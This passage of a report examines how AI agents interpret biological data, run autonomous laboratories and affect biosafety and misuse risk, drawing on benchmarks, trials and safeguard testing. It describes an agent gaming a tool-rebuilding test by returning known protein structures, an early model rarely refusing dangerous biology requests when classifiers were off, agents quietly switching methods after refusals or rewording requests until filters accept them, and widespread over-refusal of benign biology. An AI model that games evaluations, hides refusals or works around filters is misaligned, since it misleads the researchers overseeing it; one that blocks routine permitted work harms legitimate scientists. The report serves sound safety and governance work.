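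Some models did use their data. ChatNT answers questions about DNA sequences without being given any description of the gene. On a yes-or-no task about where cells cut and join RNA, its accuracy fell from 98.8% to 50.2% when the researchers shuffled the sequence. C2S-Scale's labels also depended on informative genes, even though its explanations mostly named other genes. Models seem most likely to neglect a sequence when they can get the answer more easily from the accompanying text.

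A laboratory can use this test when an agent claims that a variant's DNA sequence shows it to be harmful. The laboratory can repeat the request with the sequence of a known harmless variant, without changing the gene's description. If the answer and explanation stay the same, the agent probably didn't base either on the sequence.

An agent that uses a biological AI tool inherits the tool's weaknesses. Cai and colleagues report that AlphaFold2, which predicts protein structures very well, largely fails to show how a destabilising mutation disrupts a structure. Models that predict how cells respond when a gene is switched off have often done no better than simple linear models, or even the average of the training data. Some of these poor results are due to how researchers scored the models, since several beat the simple methods on better-calibrated measures. Cai and colleagues propose that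 each tool come with a machine-readable statement of where it is reliable, which an agent could check before using the tool. Until developers provide these statements, it is worth asking an agent to run a simple method alongside the specialised model.

### The SORT1 case

*Paper2Agent* (Miao, Davis and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that turns the software behind a research paper into tools for an agent. One such agent was built from AlphaGenome, a model that predicts how changes in DNA affect gene activity. It correctly answered all 30 test questions, such as what score AlphaGenome gives a certain variant in a certain tissue. Claude Code with the original software got 21 right, and the agent Biomni got 15. The perfect score is good evidence that the code ran properly, but it can still be hard to judge from an agent's answer whether a finding is biologically sound.

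The researchers then asked the agent why a variant on chromosome 1 is associated with LDL ("bad") cholesterol. The agent had to pick the gene responsible from several near the variant. It named *SORT1*, explaining that AlphaGenome predicted a strong effect on that gene in the liver and that the gene's protein, sortilin, helps control the release of cholesterol-carrying particles.

AlphaGenome's score for *SORT1* was 0.99982, which means that the predicted effect was more extreme than that of 99.982% of other variants, or in about the top 1 in 5,600. But two neighbouring genes, *CELSR2* and *PSRC1*, each scored 0.99998, which is the top 1 in 50,000. The scores were therefore slightly stronger evidence for these two genes than for *SORT1*, the agent's choice, and the paper that introduced AlphaGenome had emphasised the same two.

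Miao and colleagues checked a database of gene activity in human tissues and found that the variant was associated with the activity of all three genes in the liver, most strongly with that of *SORT1*. They concluded that it is hard to assign a cause confidently when a variant affects several neighbouring genes. They also see it as a strength that an agent can re-examine a published conclusion from a single prompt.

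Cai and colleagues are more critical. They accept that *SORT1* is the right gene but argue that the agent's reasoning conflicted with its own tool's output and with experimental results. The agent reported that the variant reduces *SORT1* activity, whereas experiments had found an increase. A drug developer who relied on the agent's explanation would target the right gene but might change its activity in the wrong direction.

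*Mapping Novel Pathways in Cardiovascular Disease Using eQTL Data* describes 2010 experiments in which researchers measured gene activity in 62 human livers. People with two copies of the less common variant had more than 12 times as much *SORT1* activity as people with two copies of the common one. The researchers then raised and lowered *SORT1* activity in living animals and found that this changed blood LDL cholesterol. The animal experiments are much stronger evidence than any prediction score because the researchers altered the suspected cause.

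In *Missense variants in SORT1 are associated with LDL-C in an Amish population*, Mitok, Schueler and colleagues (2023) note that later studies in mice and cell lines disagreed on whether more *SORT1* raises or lowers LDL cholesterol, so some researchers questioned whether it was the right gene. Mitok and colleagues found variants within the gene itself that were associated with LDL cholesterol, which is a different kind of evidence for *SORT1*.

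Papers had linked *SORT1* to cholesterol for 15 years, so the language model may have reproduced the answer from its training data and added the AlphaGenome score without relying on it. One correct answer can't rule this out. A better test would use variants whose target genes researchers have identified but not yet published.

Correct answers with bad reasoning also occur in medicine. *Reasoning4Sciences* (Ferdinan, Koptyra and colleagues, 2026) cites a diagnostic model that reached 95% accuracy although 68% of its logic was clinically incorrect. A reviewer should therefore check each reason against the output cited for it. In the *SORT1* case, that would have meant reading three numbers from one table.

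### Critic agents and expert review

Some systems use additional agents to check an interpretation. CASSIA, the cell-labelling system, can revise a label that fails its validator agent's check, and it flags uncertain groups of cells for a person to review. Its developers tested it on several data sets, which, according to Ang and colleagues, supports its general accuracy but does not confirm every individual label.

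The main weakness of such checks is that the critic is often a copy of the model it checks, so the two can share errors, just as repeated runs do. Both may wrongly treat a certain gene as a marker of a certain cell type, or retrieve the same misleading paper. Ang and colleagues add that warnings can get lost when one agent passes a summary to another. A critic given only "cluster 4: activated T cells, *CD69* high" can't detect that all the cells came from one donor.

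Suppose the first agent's labels are right 80% of the time, and a critic approves 90% of the right labels. If the critic makes its own, separate mistakes and approves only 20% of the wrong labels, an approved label is right with probability

(0.8 × 0.9) ÷ (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.72 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 95%.

If the critic shares most of the first agent's misconceptions and approves 70% of the wrong labels, the probability that an approved label is correct is 0.72 ÷ 0.86 ≈ 84%, only four percentage points higher than before the approval. These rates are invented, but a laboratory can test its own critic by giving it a few dozen labels known to be wrong. If the critic approves most of them, its approval is very weak evidence that a label is correct.

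Experts bring knowledge that does not come from the model. CellVoyager explores single-cell data by writing and running code in a notebook, and uses each result to choose its next analysis. Its developers had experts assess the results of their case studies. Such an assessment can establish that an interpretation is plausible, but experts can find a wrong explanation plausible too if it is well written and familiar.

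An audit of Kosmos, a research agent from Edison Scientific, suggests that reviewers should check an agent's interpretations most closely. Mitchener and colleagues (2025) had independent scientists judge 102 statements from Kosmos's reports, and 79.4% were accurate. The figure was 85.5% for statements based on data analysis and 82.1% for those based on the literature, but only 57.9% for those that combined evidence into an interpretation. The sample was small and Kosmos's developers published the audit, so the exact rates may not apply to other agents. But the gap is plausible, since an interpretation can be wrong even when each fact behind it is correct.

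The order in which an expert sees the material may also matter. For the blood study, the group could show an immunologist the gene table and sample list before the agent's explanation, and ask what the data suggest. If the immunologist mentions an antiviral response without being prompted, that is stronger evidence than agreement with an explanation that already proposes one. The group could also include a table from mislabelled samples to see whether the expert finds a convincing story there too.

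### When only an experiment can decide

Agents can now produce ideas faster than laboratories can test them. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls how to validate AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders. Some ideas are fairly quick to test, such as whether a designed protein attaches to its target. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that outside laboratories made proteins designed by Claude and, for 14 of 15 chosen targets, found proteins that attached. This measurement does not depend on how well the agent argued for the design.

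A discovery that Anthropic announced in September 2026 had not reached that stage. CRISPR is a bacterial defence against viruses, and biologists use its cutting enzymes to edit genes. *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that about 950 Claude agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an unusual pattern in the DNA of viruses. Anthropic described it as a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR.

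Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had done doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, disputed how independent the discovery was, telling Hunt it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work by the Copenhagen team, which had been sharing its research with Claude. Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the agents' search more than the company suggested.

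Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not read them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). If this is correct, it rules out the two most direct ways the Copenhagen work could have reached the agents. It does not address Mestre's own suspicion about human guidance. The best evidence on that would be the instructions people gave the agents and the complete record of what the agents searched and rejected.

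The dispute also affects how much evidence the two findings provide together. If the Copenhagen team and the agents found the same pattern independently, each finding supports the other's claim that the pattern is real and worth studying. The second finding adds much less if information passed from one group to the other, even indirectly. Independent discovery is quite possible, since anyone can search the public DNA databases.

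Neither account establishes what the enzymes do, and Hunt reported that their function was unknown as of early October. Similar sequences are a good reason to investigate, but related enzymes can do different jobs, and a search this large will turn up some patterns that look meaningful by chance. To learn what the enzymes do, someone has to produce them and test whether they act on DNA or RNA, with a deliberately inactivated version for comparison.

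## Approving and supervising experiments that agents design or run

Finding out what an enzyme does, or whether the genes in the blood study really respond to a virus, requires an experiment. A group can rerun a faulty analysis from saved files, but a faulty experiment can use up a patient's last blood sample or cause a spill, and the group can't undo either.

Suppose the agent proposes a follow-up to the blood study. The experiment would test whether interferon, a protein that cells release when they detect a virus, makes the same antiviral genes more active in cultured blood cells from new donors. A robot would do the pipetting. The group has to decide whether to approve the experiment and how closely to supervise it.

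### From a plan to physical work

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering*, describe AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that works with DNA and RNA. A request passes through five stages:

1. Protocol. A planning agent turns the request into a list of steps. One agent searches the literature for it, and another checks which reagents are in stock.

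2. Machine instructions. A programming agent turns the steps into code, using a menu of basic commands for each instrument. A thermal cycler, which heats and cools tubes, has two: set the temperature and start. Without these menus, the agent wrote only general pseudocode that no instrument could run.

3. Physical run. Another agent schedules the code, and pipettes and robotic arms carry it out. With a remote laboratory, the instructions go over the internet to another organisation's robots.

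4. Measurement. An instrument returns numbers, such as the brightness of a fluorescent dye, and an agent interprets them.

5. Next plan. If the result falls short of the goal, one agent suggests a reason and the planning agent writes a new protocol.

*Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for such laboratories, describes the main weakness in this chain as a "syntax-to-safety gap", in which a language model can write valid commands without understanding their physical effects.

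One of AutoDNA's tests detects a pig virus with a commercial kit. It uses 42 microlitres of buffer, 5 of sample and 3 of activator, according to 新浪网's *刚刚，上海交大AI原生实验室AutoDNA登上Nature* (2026), a Chinese report on the laboratory. If an agent got the unit wrong and wrote 5 millilitres of sample, a limit on volume would easily catch the error, because that is 25 times what a 0.2-millilitre tube holds. Writing 50 microlitres instead of 5 is harder to catch, because the total of 95 still fits in the tube. The test might fail, and the group would have used ten times as much sample as it needed.

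The interferon experiment also needs untreated cells from the same donors as a control. Thawing and handling can change a cell's gene activity, and without the control the agent might attribute those changes to interferon. That mistake wastes work but hurts nobody. Leaving out a control is dangerous, however, in a test of whether a sample is safe to handle. Unless the test includes a sample that should give a positive result, a broken test can give the same negative result as a safe sample, and a technician may open the tube without protection.

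A misread result can spoil every later round of experiments. If a plate of 96 wells goes into the reader the wrong way round, the reading for the first well comes from the last. An agent testing how interferon affects certain genes may then conclude that it lowers their activity, and design the next experiment to find out why. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists sample mix-ups among the common problems of biological experiments, along with contamination, gradual drift, ambiguous protocols and failures that raise no alarm.

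Misread results are also a problem outside biology. The A-Lab in Berkeley reported in *Nature* in 2023 that it had made dozens of new materials within days. According to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, the report was corrected after outside researchers questioned the results.

### What AutoDNA's agents did

*Nature* published the AutoDNA results in November 2026. The agents ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, and controlled more than 20 types of instrument.

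In the largest demonstration, the researchers asked the system in ordinary language to store a sentence by Stephen Hawking in DNA and read it back. The agents designed a code, made 78 short strands of DNA, sequenced them and recovered the sentence exactly. The run took 11,382 hardware operations over 203.5 hours. Even very reliable equipment will probably need a person's help during a run that long. If each operation had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fault that needed a person, 32% of runs would finish without help (0.9999¹¹³⁸²).

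The agents also looked for better conditions for making DNA with enzymes, which add one letter at a time. In the 2025 version, they changed a washing buffer, added a detergent and raised several concentrations. The yield per letter rose from 93.0% to 98.0%, and they stopped when a shorter reaction time lowered it slightly. One change raised the yield only from 93.98% to 94.20%. A difference that small could be measurement noise, so an agent should repeat the measurement before building on the result.

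新浪网 reports an average yield of 97.8% per letter in the *Nature* version, about the same as for a published procedure that experts had optimised. At that rate, 84% of eight-letter strands would be complete (0.978⁸), but about 11% of 100-letter strands. Wu and colleagues used eight-letter strands in their 2025 storage test.

EconoTimes' *Shanghai Jiao Tong’s AutoDNA Coordinates Work Across More Than 20 Types* (2026) also reports that AutoDNA ran several protocols at once 3.2 times as fast, and that it found a cancer mutation, KRAS G13D, that clinical testing had found too. The mutation finding is a useful check against a known answer, but a single sample can't show how often the system would miss a mutation or report one that isn't there.

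### What people still did

People built and configured the laboratory and prepared the reagents. During the storage run, they cleared away waste and, according to VnExpress' *Tác nhân AI tự vận hành phòng thí nghiệm sinh học* (2026), replaced buffers and tubes and added 108 pipette tips. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) adds that people helped with a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results.

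Turner also points out that the demonstrations involved only DNA and RNA, not living cells or animals, and did not test whether novices could use the system for dangerous work. AutoDNA's success is therefore weak evidence that a robot could do the interferon experiment, which requires keeping cells alive and uncontaminated for days.

The synthetic biologist Julius Lucks, whom Turner quotes from *Nature*'s news coverage, criticised the lack of human oversight: "You set up this operation, and then you're not in the loop." Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's developers, replied that the laboratory would need a dedicated biosafety and biosecurity plan, including steps that a person must authorise and a way to monitor and pause experiments. Chen largely accepted the criticism, and the reply suggests that AutoDNA lacked at least some of these safeguards during the demonstrations.

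However, having a person check every operation would not work. AutoDNA performed about 56 operations an hour, day and night. At ten seconds each, checking all of them would take nearly 32 hours. People can realistically approve the protocol and its limits, then handle exceptions.

Software has to do some of the checking. AutoDNA first runs its code in a simulation that tracks liquid volumes, the position of tubes and plates, and instrument settings. In one case, the simulation caught code that would have measured fluorescence before the sample was in the instrument. In another test, the programming agent found that its code had left out a reagent transfer, so the machines would have heated and measured empty wells.

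But the simulation can't catch every problem. The most common error in AutoDNA's DNA was a missing letter, which Wu and colleagues think came mainly from clumping of the magnetic beads that hold the strands. A simulation that tracks volumes and positions would not predict the clumping. It also can't show whether an experiment should be done at all. James Zou, who wrote a commentary for *Nature*, recommends screening proposed experiments for misuse as a separate step.

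### A laboratory driven by GPT-5

The other well-documented example is the collaboration between OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks to find a cheaper mixture of ingredients for making proteins outside living cells. The reactions take place in a tube and use the protein-making machinery of cells.

Before the robots ran a design from GPT-5, software checked that it made scientific sense and that the equipment could carry it out. The system tested more than 36,000 mixtures in two months, according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*.

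Che, Thavarajah and colleagues report in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that the cost per gram of protein fell by 40% compared with the best earlier result, and that the amount of protein per litre rose by 27%. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* reports that production rose from 2.39 to 3.04 grams per litre, and that the cost of the reagents alone fell from $60 to $26 per gram. The earlier benchmark came from the Stanford laboratory of Michael Jewett, who called the new result "a pretty big deal". OpenAI and Ginkgo both stood to gain from a good result, but another laboratory could check yield and cost fairly easily.

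This was a good problem to give an agent because a bad mixture usually just makes less protein, and nothing in the tube can grow or infect anyone. Nobody could have reviewed 36,000 mixtures one by one, so the group had to rely on the safety of the ingredients and the automatic check. That arrangement would be much harder to justify for experiments with a microbe that causes disease.

### Can a model recognise a laboratory hazard?

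People would have less to check if an agent could judge hazards reliably. *LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models judge hazards in 164 robot tasks. A robot with cameras on its head, torso and wrists recorded scenes at a workbench, a fume hood and a sink. Models answered 1,439 multiple-choice questions about the scenes. In a second test, they had to identify what was unsafe, explain the danger and write a plan.

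The tasks follow the laboratory standard of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and have four levels of danger. The robot may act alone at the lowest level and should verify or correct its own work at the next. It must stop and alert a person if there is a moderate hazard, and it must refuse if there is a serious violation.

| | Multiple choice | Overall safety score | Plans that passed | Correct on the two most dangerous levels |
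|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92.0% | 87.3 | 85.4% | 94.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.4% | 53.7 | 50.0% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.1% | 52.6 | 42.1% | 77.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 73.2% | 51.2 | 41.5% | 72.1% |

The models look much closer to human performance on the multiple-choice test than on the second test. The second test is the better guide, because people in a real laboratory aren't given four possible hazards to choose from. The last column matters most for supervision because GPT-5.2 apparently underestimated the danger in nearly all the cases it got wrong, so it would often have continued when it should have stopped.

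A model's safety score averages ten measures, including exact lists of unsafe objects, so a score of 53.7 does not mean that the model acts dangerously half the time. GPT-5.2 wrote many of the tasks, which may have raised its score a little. All of these models date from March 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. But a laboratory shouldn't assume so without testing its agent on photographs of its own benches, including some with a planted hazard such as an open waste bottle.

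Giving an agent the safety manual may not make it safer. *Contextual Distraction* (2026) highlights a study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in which adding retrieved documents often made language models' answers about laboratory safety worse. The retrieved text can evidently distract a model from the hazard in the question. Critical limits should therefore be built into the equipment as well as written in the manual.

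### Would more experiments mean more accidents?

*A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, by Bhuvana Sudarshan and Rebecca Hersman, argues that accidents deserve more attention in discussions of AI and biology, most of which concern people who intend harm. The paper, published in August 2026 by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, notes that laboratory accidents are a persistent and well-documented source of harm. AI is making advanced work possible for more people, which may raise the total number of accidents even if each experiment is no more dangerous than before.

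A hypothetical laboratory that has 1 accident per 10,000 experiments and runs 1,000 experiments a year should expect 0.1 accidents a year, or one a decade. If agents allow it to run 10,000 a year at the same accident rate, the expected number rises to 1 a year, and the chance of at least one accident in a given year rises from about 10% to 63%.

The risk of accidents also depends on who does the experiments. Sudarshan and Hersman are concerned about "gray zone" actors, such as hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories, who mean no harm but work outside the usual safety systems or at their margins. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 experiments move to such places, where the accident rate is ten times as high, at 1 in 1,000. The expected number of accidents becomes 9,000 ÷ 10,000 + 1,000 ÷ 1,000 = 1.9, and more than half of them would come from the experiments that moved.

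The opposing argument is that machines make fewer mistakes than people. Le Cong, a Stanford researcher who co-founded the laboratory AI system LabOS, told the biotechnology magazine GEN that automation can improve reproducibility by repeating details such as temperatures exactly. Cong cited a survey of 1,500 scientists in which about 70% had failed to replicate other people's experiments and half had failed to replicate their own. He also compared laboratory agents to self-driving cars, which crash 68% less often per mile than human drivers in the same conditions.

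Robots can also keep people away from hazards. Michigan Public (2026) described one-armed robots at Ginkgo's laboratory in Boston working inside glass enclosures while a track carried equipment between them. A splash inside an enclosure is less likely to reach anyone's face, and staff avoid needle pricks when a robot handles the needle.

Both arguments can be right. If automation cut the accident rate per experiment by 68%, as with the cars, 10,000 experiments would lead to 0.32 accidents a year. That is about a third of the 1 accident expected without the improvement, but still about three times the 0.1 expected with 1,000 experiments. To keep the number at 0.1, the rate per experiment would have to fall tenfold.

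The comparison with cars is only suggestive, because Cong offered no accident rate for laboratories, and a failure to replicate an experiment is not an accident. Automation also changes who is exposed. People still restock reagents, remove waste and repair jammed machines, and they may open an enclosure without knowing what spilled inside. A coding error can make a robot dispense the wrong volume into all 96 wells of a plate, whereas a person who misreads a volume may spoil only one tube.

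Sudarshan and Hersman propose a central registry of incidents and near misses that involve AI and biology. The registry would be far more useful if laboratories also reported how many experiments they ran, since a count of incidents alone isn't enough to calculate how often they occur. Sudarshan and Hersman also want insurers, funders and investors to consider biosafety standards, and call for physical containment standards for autonomous laboratories, with conditions under which an experiment must halt for review.

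### An approval procedure

A laboratory can begin with the safety procedures it already has and add controls for the agent. For the interferon experiment, the approval might cover six points:

| Step | Decision for the interferon experiment | Existing US rules |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Donated blood may carry an infection | OSHA requires an exposure control plan for work with human blood |
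| Containment level | Level 2 of 4, the usual level for human blood | Binding for some materials and funders |
| Simulation | Run the full code with the real plate layout | Usually left to the laboratory |
| Equipment limits | Maximum volumes and speeds, approved reagents only | General workplace safety rules, with little specific to agents |
| Stop conditions | Pause if a control fails or a tube is missing | GovAI has proposed standards |
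| Responsible person | A named scientist who can halt the run | Required for some hazards |

The legal requirements for an experiment depend on its materials and funding. Institutions with US National Institutes of Health funding for recombinant DNA research must have a biosafety committee to review many of these experiments and set their containment. Laboratories with the most dangerous microbes and toxins must register under the Federal Select Agent Program and name a responsible official. OSHA's laboratory standard requires a plan for chemical hazards and an officer to oversee it. In the European Union, employers must assess the risks that biological agents pose to their workers. These duties still apply when an AI agent writes the protocol. But CSET's *Anticipating Biological Risk*, a report from a Georgetown University research centre, found that US oversight of research mainly covers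 federally funded work, so a private laboratory may face fewer checks.

Whoever assesses the risk should first ask whether a less hazardous experiment would answer the question. For example, if an agent proposed infecting the cells with a live virus, the group could test the main claim with interferon instead, because it triggers much of the same antiviral response. People should also choose the containment level themselves, because the models in LABSHIELD often underestimated serious hazards.

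An experiment that runs in a loop needs approval for a range of conditions, since the protocol changes after every round. The group can list the permitted reagents, set a maximum concentration for each and limit the number of rounds. The agent should need new approval for anything outside that range. AutoDNA's agents chose which conditions to explore, and one of their improvements was to use more cobalt chloride, which is toxic. The amounts were tiny, but a maximum would ensure that a person considered the hazard before the agent exceeded it.

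The instrument controller should enforce these limits, as the harness does for an agent that analyses data. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes a system that stores limits as rules a computer can check. The rules cover container capacity, space for moving parts, maximum shaking speeds and which chemicals may be mixed. A protocol that breaks a rule fails in simulation and never reaches the robot. Because manufacturers use different programming interfaces, a laboratory may have to rewrite and retest such checks for its own equipment.

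After the simulation, the robot can do a trial with coloured water, which shows whether it reaches the right wells without spilling. The group can then run a trial with one donor's cells before using the rest.

Stop conditions should be detectable by a sensor or script, such as a lost connection, a wrong liquid level or a control outside its expected range. Stopping also has to leave the laboratory safe. The robot should halt, but the airflow that contains the sample should keep running, and the incubator should stay warm so the cells survive. The agent shouldn't be able to restart the run by itself, and people need an emergency stop that works even if the agent's software has crashed.

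Cong recommends adding a rule to the agent's instructions: "Any actions not explicitly stated in the protocol need human approval." This is a good default, but it would have made AutoDNA wait for approval of some sensible changes. In the 2025 tests, the programming agent added a step to close the tubes before heating, which prevents evaporation. When another experiment was using the heater, the agent switched to a thermal cycler that could hold the same temperature. A group can approve such routine changes in advance and still require human approval for a new reagent, a higher concentration or the removal of a control.

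The responsible person has to be reachable for as long as the robot is working, which for AutoDNA's storage run would have meant more than eight days and nights. Several people can share this in shifts, provided everyone knows who is in charge at any time. They also need a record they can read quickly. The system in *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* matches each line of code with video of the robot and the contents of each well. If the untreated cells show a strong antiviral response, for example, the scientist on duty can check whether the robot put interferon in the wrong wells before deciding whether to continue.

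## Assessing and limiting deliberate misuse

An approval procedure only helps people who want their experiment to be safe, because someone who means harm will skip it. The worry is that agents could give such a person expertise that used to take years of training.

Biological AI tools usually require some specialist knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of leading AI models, describes in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) how an agent can reduce the knowledge needed by choosing a tool, translating its inputs and outputs into ordinary language, and troubleshooting. Legitimate laboratories want the same help, so a developer can't remove these abilities to prevent misuse without making the agent less useful to them.

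### Novices, experts and physical work

*Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* (Righetti, Lukosiute and Black) describes how biosecurity researchers first sorted the risks from AI into two groups. Language models "raise the floor" by giving novices access to existing knowledge, while biological AI tools "raise the ceiling" by letting experts design things they could not have designed before. Agents blur this division because novices can have them operate the specialised tools, and experts can use them to try far more designs.

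It still helps to distinguish evidence about a higher floor, which means that more people could attempt something harmful, from evidence about a higher ceiling, which could make a few skilled people more dangerous. An expert with a well-equipped laboratory has little use for beginner's instructions, so a test on novices provides almost no information about that expert.

Assessments of misuse also have to distinguish computation from physical work. A digital design can cause infection only if someone obtains the materials, carries out the procedure, and ends up with a product that works. The main studies each measured a different part of this process.

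### Agents that use or rebuild biological tools

Lee, Worland and colleagues at the research organisation RAND tested seven agents on the first steps of using biological tools in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (2026). When asked which tool performs a given function, many scored around 80%. All seven did worse when they had to work out what kind of tool a project needed from its description. Refusals explain part of the drop, but the agents that answered nearly everything also did worse.

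The agents then operated two tools on simplified tasks. They often succeeded, but most could not do so consistently, and many failures came from mishandling data or working unsupervised. Adding biological detail to the request helped on only some tasks, so even an expert may find it hard to predict what information an agent needs.

Lee and colleagues conclude that agents can manage the initial steps and that their design ability should be tested more closely. Nobody made or tested a physical product. Their report came out in June 2026, before GPT-6 Astra, so its reliability results are probably out of date.

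RAND's agents started with working tools. Some developers keep their tools private, partly to prevent misuse, so the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to test whether an agent could rebuild a tool from its published description. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes the test. Four agents received training data and either the abstract or the full text of the paper describing a tool. They had 12 hours, one graphics processor and no internet access. The score was the rebuilt tool's performance on one measure, as a percentage of the original's.

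All four agents matched the simplest of the three tools, which designs small molecules. Claude Opus 5 averaged 101% on the second tool, which designs protein sequences, when given the abstract and 110% when given the full paper. The other three averaged between 77% and 92% with the full paper. No agent clearly rebuilt the third and most complex tool. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 100% on it, but did so by returning copies of known protein structures instead of training a model to generate new ones. The average cost per attempt ranged from $13 to $31, depending on the tool.

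A score above 100% doesn't mean that the agent built a better tool, because it was optimising for a single measure and the original developers were not. The agent may also have relied on memory. A language model that read the logs found clear signs of recalled details in 7 of the 72 attempts and possible signs in 17 more, mostly for the second tool, whose code is public. The agent's failure on the third tool may be partly due to the time limit, since the tool's own training code scored zero when the researchers ran it for 12 hours.

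The agents also received the data, which may be the hardest part to get. Righetti and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold2 on 2026 hardware could cost as little as $50,000, while the protein structures it learned from cost about $12 billion. They think data may be a strong bottleneck for harmful tools too, but are unsure how widely this applies across biology.

Newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, have overtaken the four models in the test. Claude Fable 5 refused to do the test.

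### Novices in the laboratory

The organisation Active Site measured physical work directly in a randomised trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks they worked without instruction on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus. One group had language models and the internet, and the other had only the internet.

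Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, but nine successes are too few for a firm conclusion. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. The researchers had expected success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

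The AI group did, however, have higher success rates on four of the five tasks, and a larger share of it reached each of 21 of the 22 intermediate stages. A pooled analysis of the tasks estimated a benefit of about 1.4-fold on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers added this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it carries less weight than the planned one. Together, the results suggest that these models help modestly and that a very large effect is unlikely.

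Studies of computer-based work found much larger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biology questions. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports a test of whether non-experts could write a feasible laboratory protocol.

| Work measured | Study | Success with AI relative to internet alone |
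|---|---|---|
| Answering biology questions | Zhang and colleagues | 4.16 times |
| Writing a feasible protocol | AISI | Almost 5 times |
| Growing cells | Hong and colleagues | 1.25 times (not significant) |
| Completing the core laboratory tasks | Hong and colleagues | 0.79 times (not significant) |

The studies used different models and people, so the ratios are only roughly comparable, but the benefit seems to be much smaller in the laboratory than on computer-based tasks. AISI also found in internal studies that novices with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, according to Transformer. That is compatible with the trial, in which a few people in both groups succeeded.

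A common explanation for the gap is tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing the work. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because video shows what a technique looks like.

Bad advice was another cause. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations for one task in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, only 29 made their last attempt with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. The hands-on success rate was therefore up to 41%, rather than the 20% obtained by counting all 60 people. This is an upper estimate because people who planned well may also have been more careful at the bench.

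Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. The trial used models from the Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI o3 generation, which are all obsolete, so it may understate how much help a current model could give. The models also ran without the filters that companies use to block dangerous biological requests, and a public version would block some of that help. Participants also had a fully equipped laboratory, which a real novice would have to find or build.

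### Refusals, monitoring and false alarms

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and many add a separate program, called a classifier, that screens requests or answers and blocks some. They can also monitor accounts for suspicious patterns across many conversations that might each look harmless.

Several layers of safeguards are useful because any one of them can fail. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version of the model that rarely refused one category of dangerous request when OpenAI switched off the external classifiers. Versions with the full safeguards always refused. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every such request even without the classifiers. This is a good reason to let outsiders test a model before its release and to test the layers separately.

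Refusals also stop legitimate work. SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark has 542 prompts, ranging from harmless biology to topics that could contribute to a catastrophe. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (SecureBio, 2026) shows that one Anthropic model answered only about 37% of the benign prompts until early November 2026, when the figure jumped to 57%. Most other models' scores barely changed in that period. A laboratory that relied on this model might have had a request refused one week and accepted the next, or accepted and then refused if the developer had tightened the filter instead.

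LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes the bioengineering writer Patrick Boyle on using leading models in May 2026: "my daily experience is one of frustration." Refusals also interfere with safety research. In RAND's tests, closed models often declined tasks involving viral proteins, which made their capabilities harder to measure.

Some false refusals are unavoidable because malicious users are so rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of a million biology requests come from someone who means harm, and a filter blocks 95% of those and 2% of the rest. It would stop 9 or 10 malicious requests and about 20,000 legitimate ones. Even a much better filter would block far more researchers than attackers. Blocking that much legitimate work may well be justified for the few topics that could lead to a pandemic, but it would be hard to justify for routine analysis of human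 blood cells.

For a legitimate group, the practical problem with refusals is that an agent may stop halfway through a run or switch to a weaker method without reporting it. If the harness reports the refusal, the group can apply for verified access or do that step with ordinary software. The group shouldn't let the agent reword the request until it is accepted, because nobody would then know what the agent had finally asked for.

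### Checking who the user is

Under vetted access, a developer gives more capable or less restricted versions of a model to people whose identity and institution it has checked. A virologist could get help with a question that the model would refuse to answer for an anonymous user. BioTIER's middle tier covers such topics, which SecureBio thinks verified researchers should be able to discuss.

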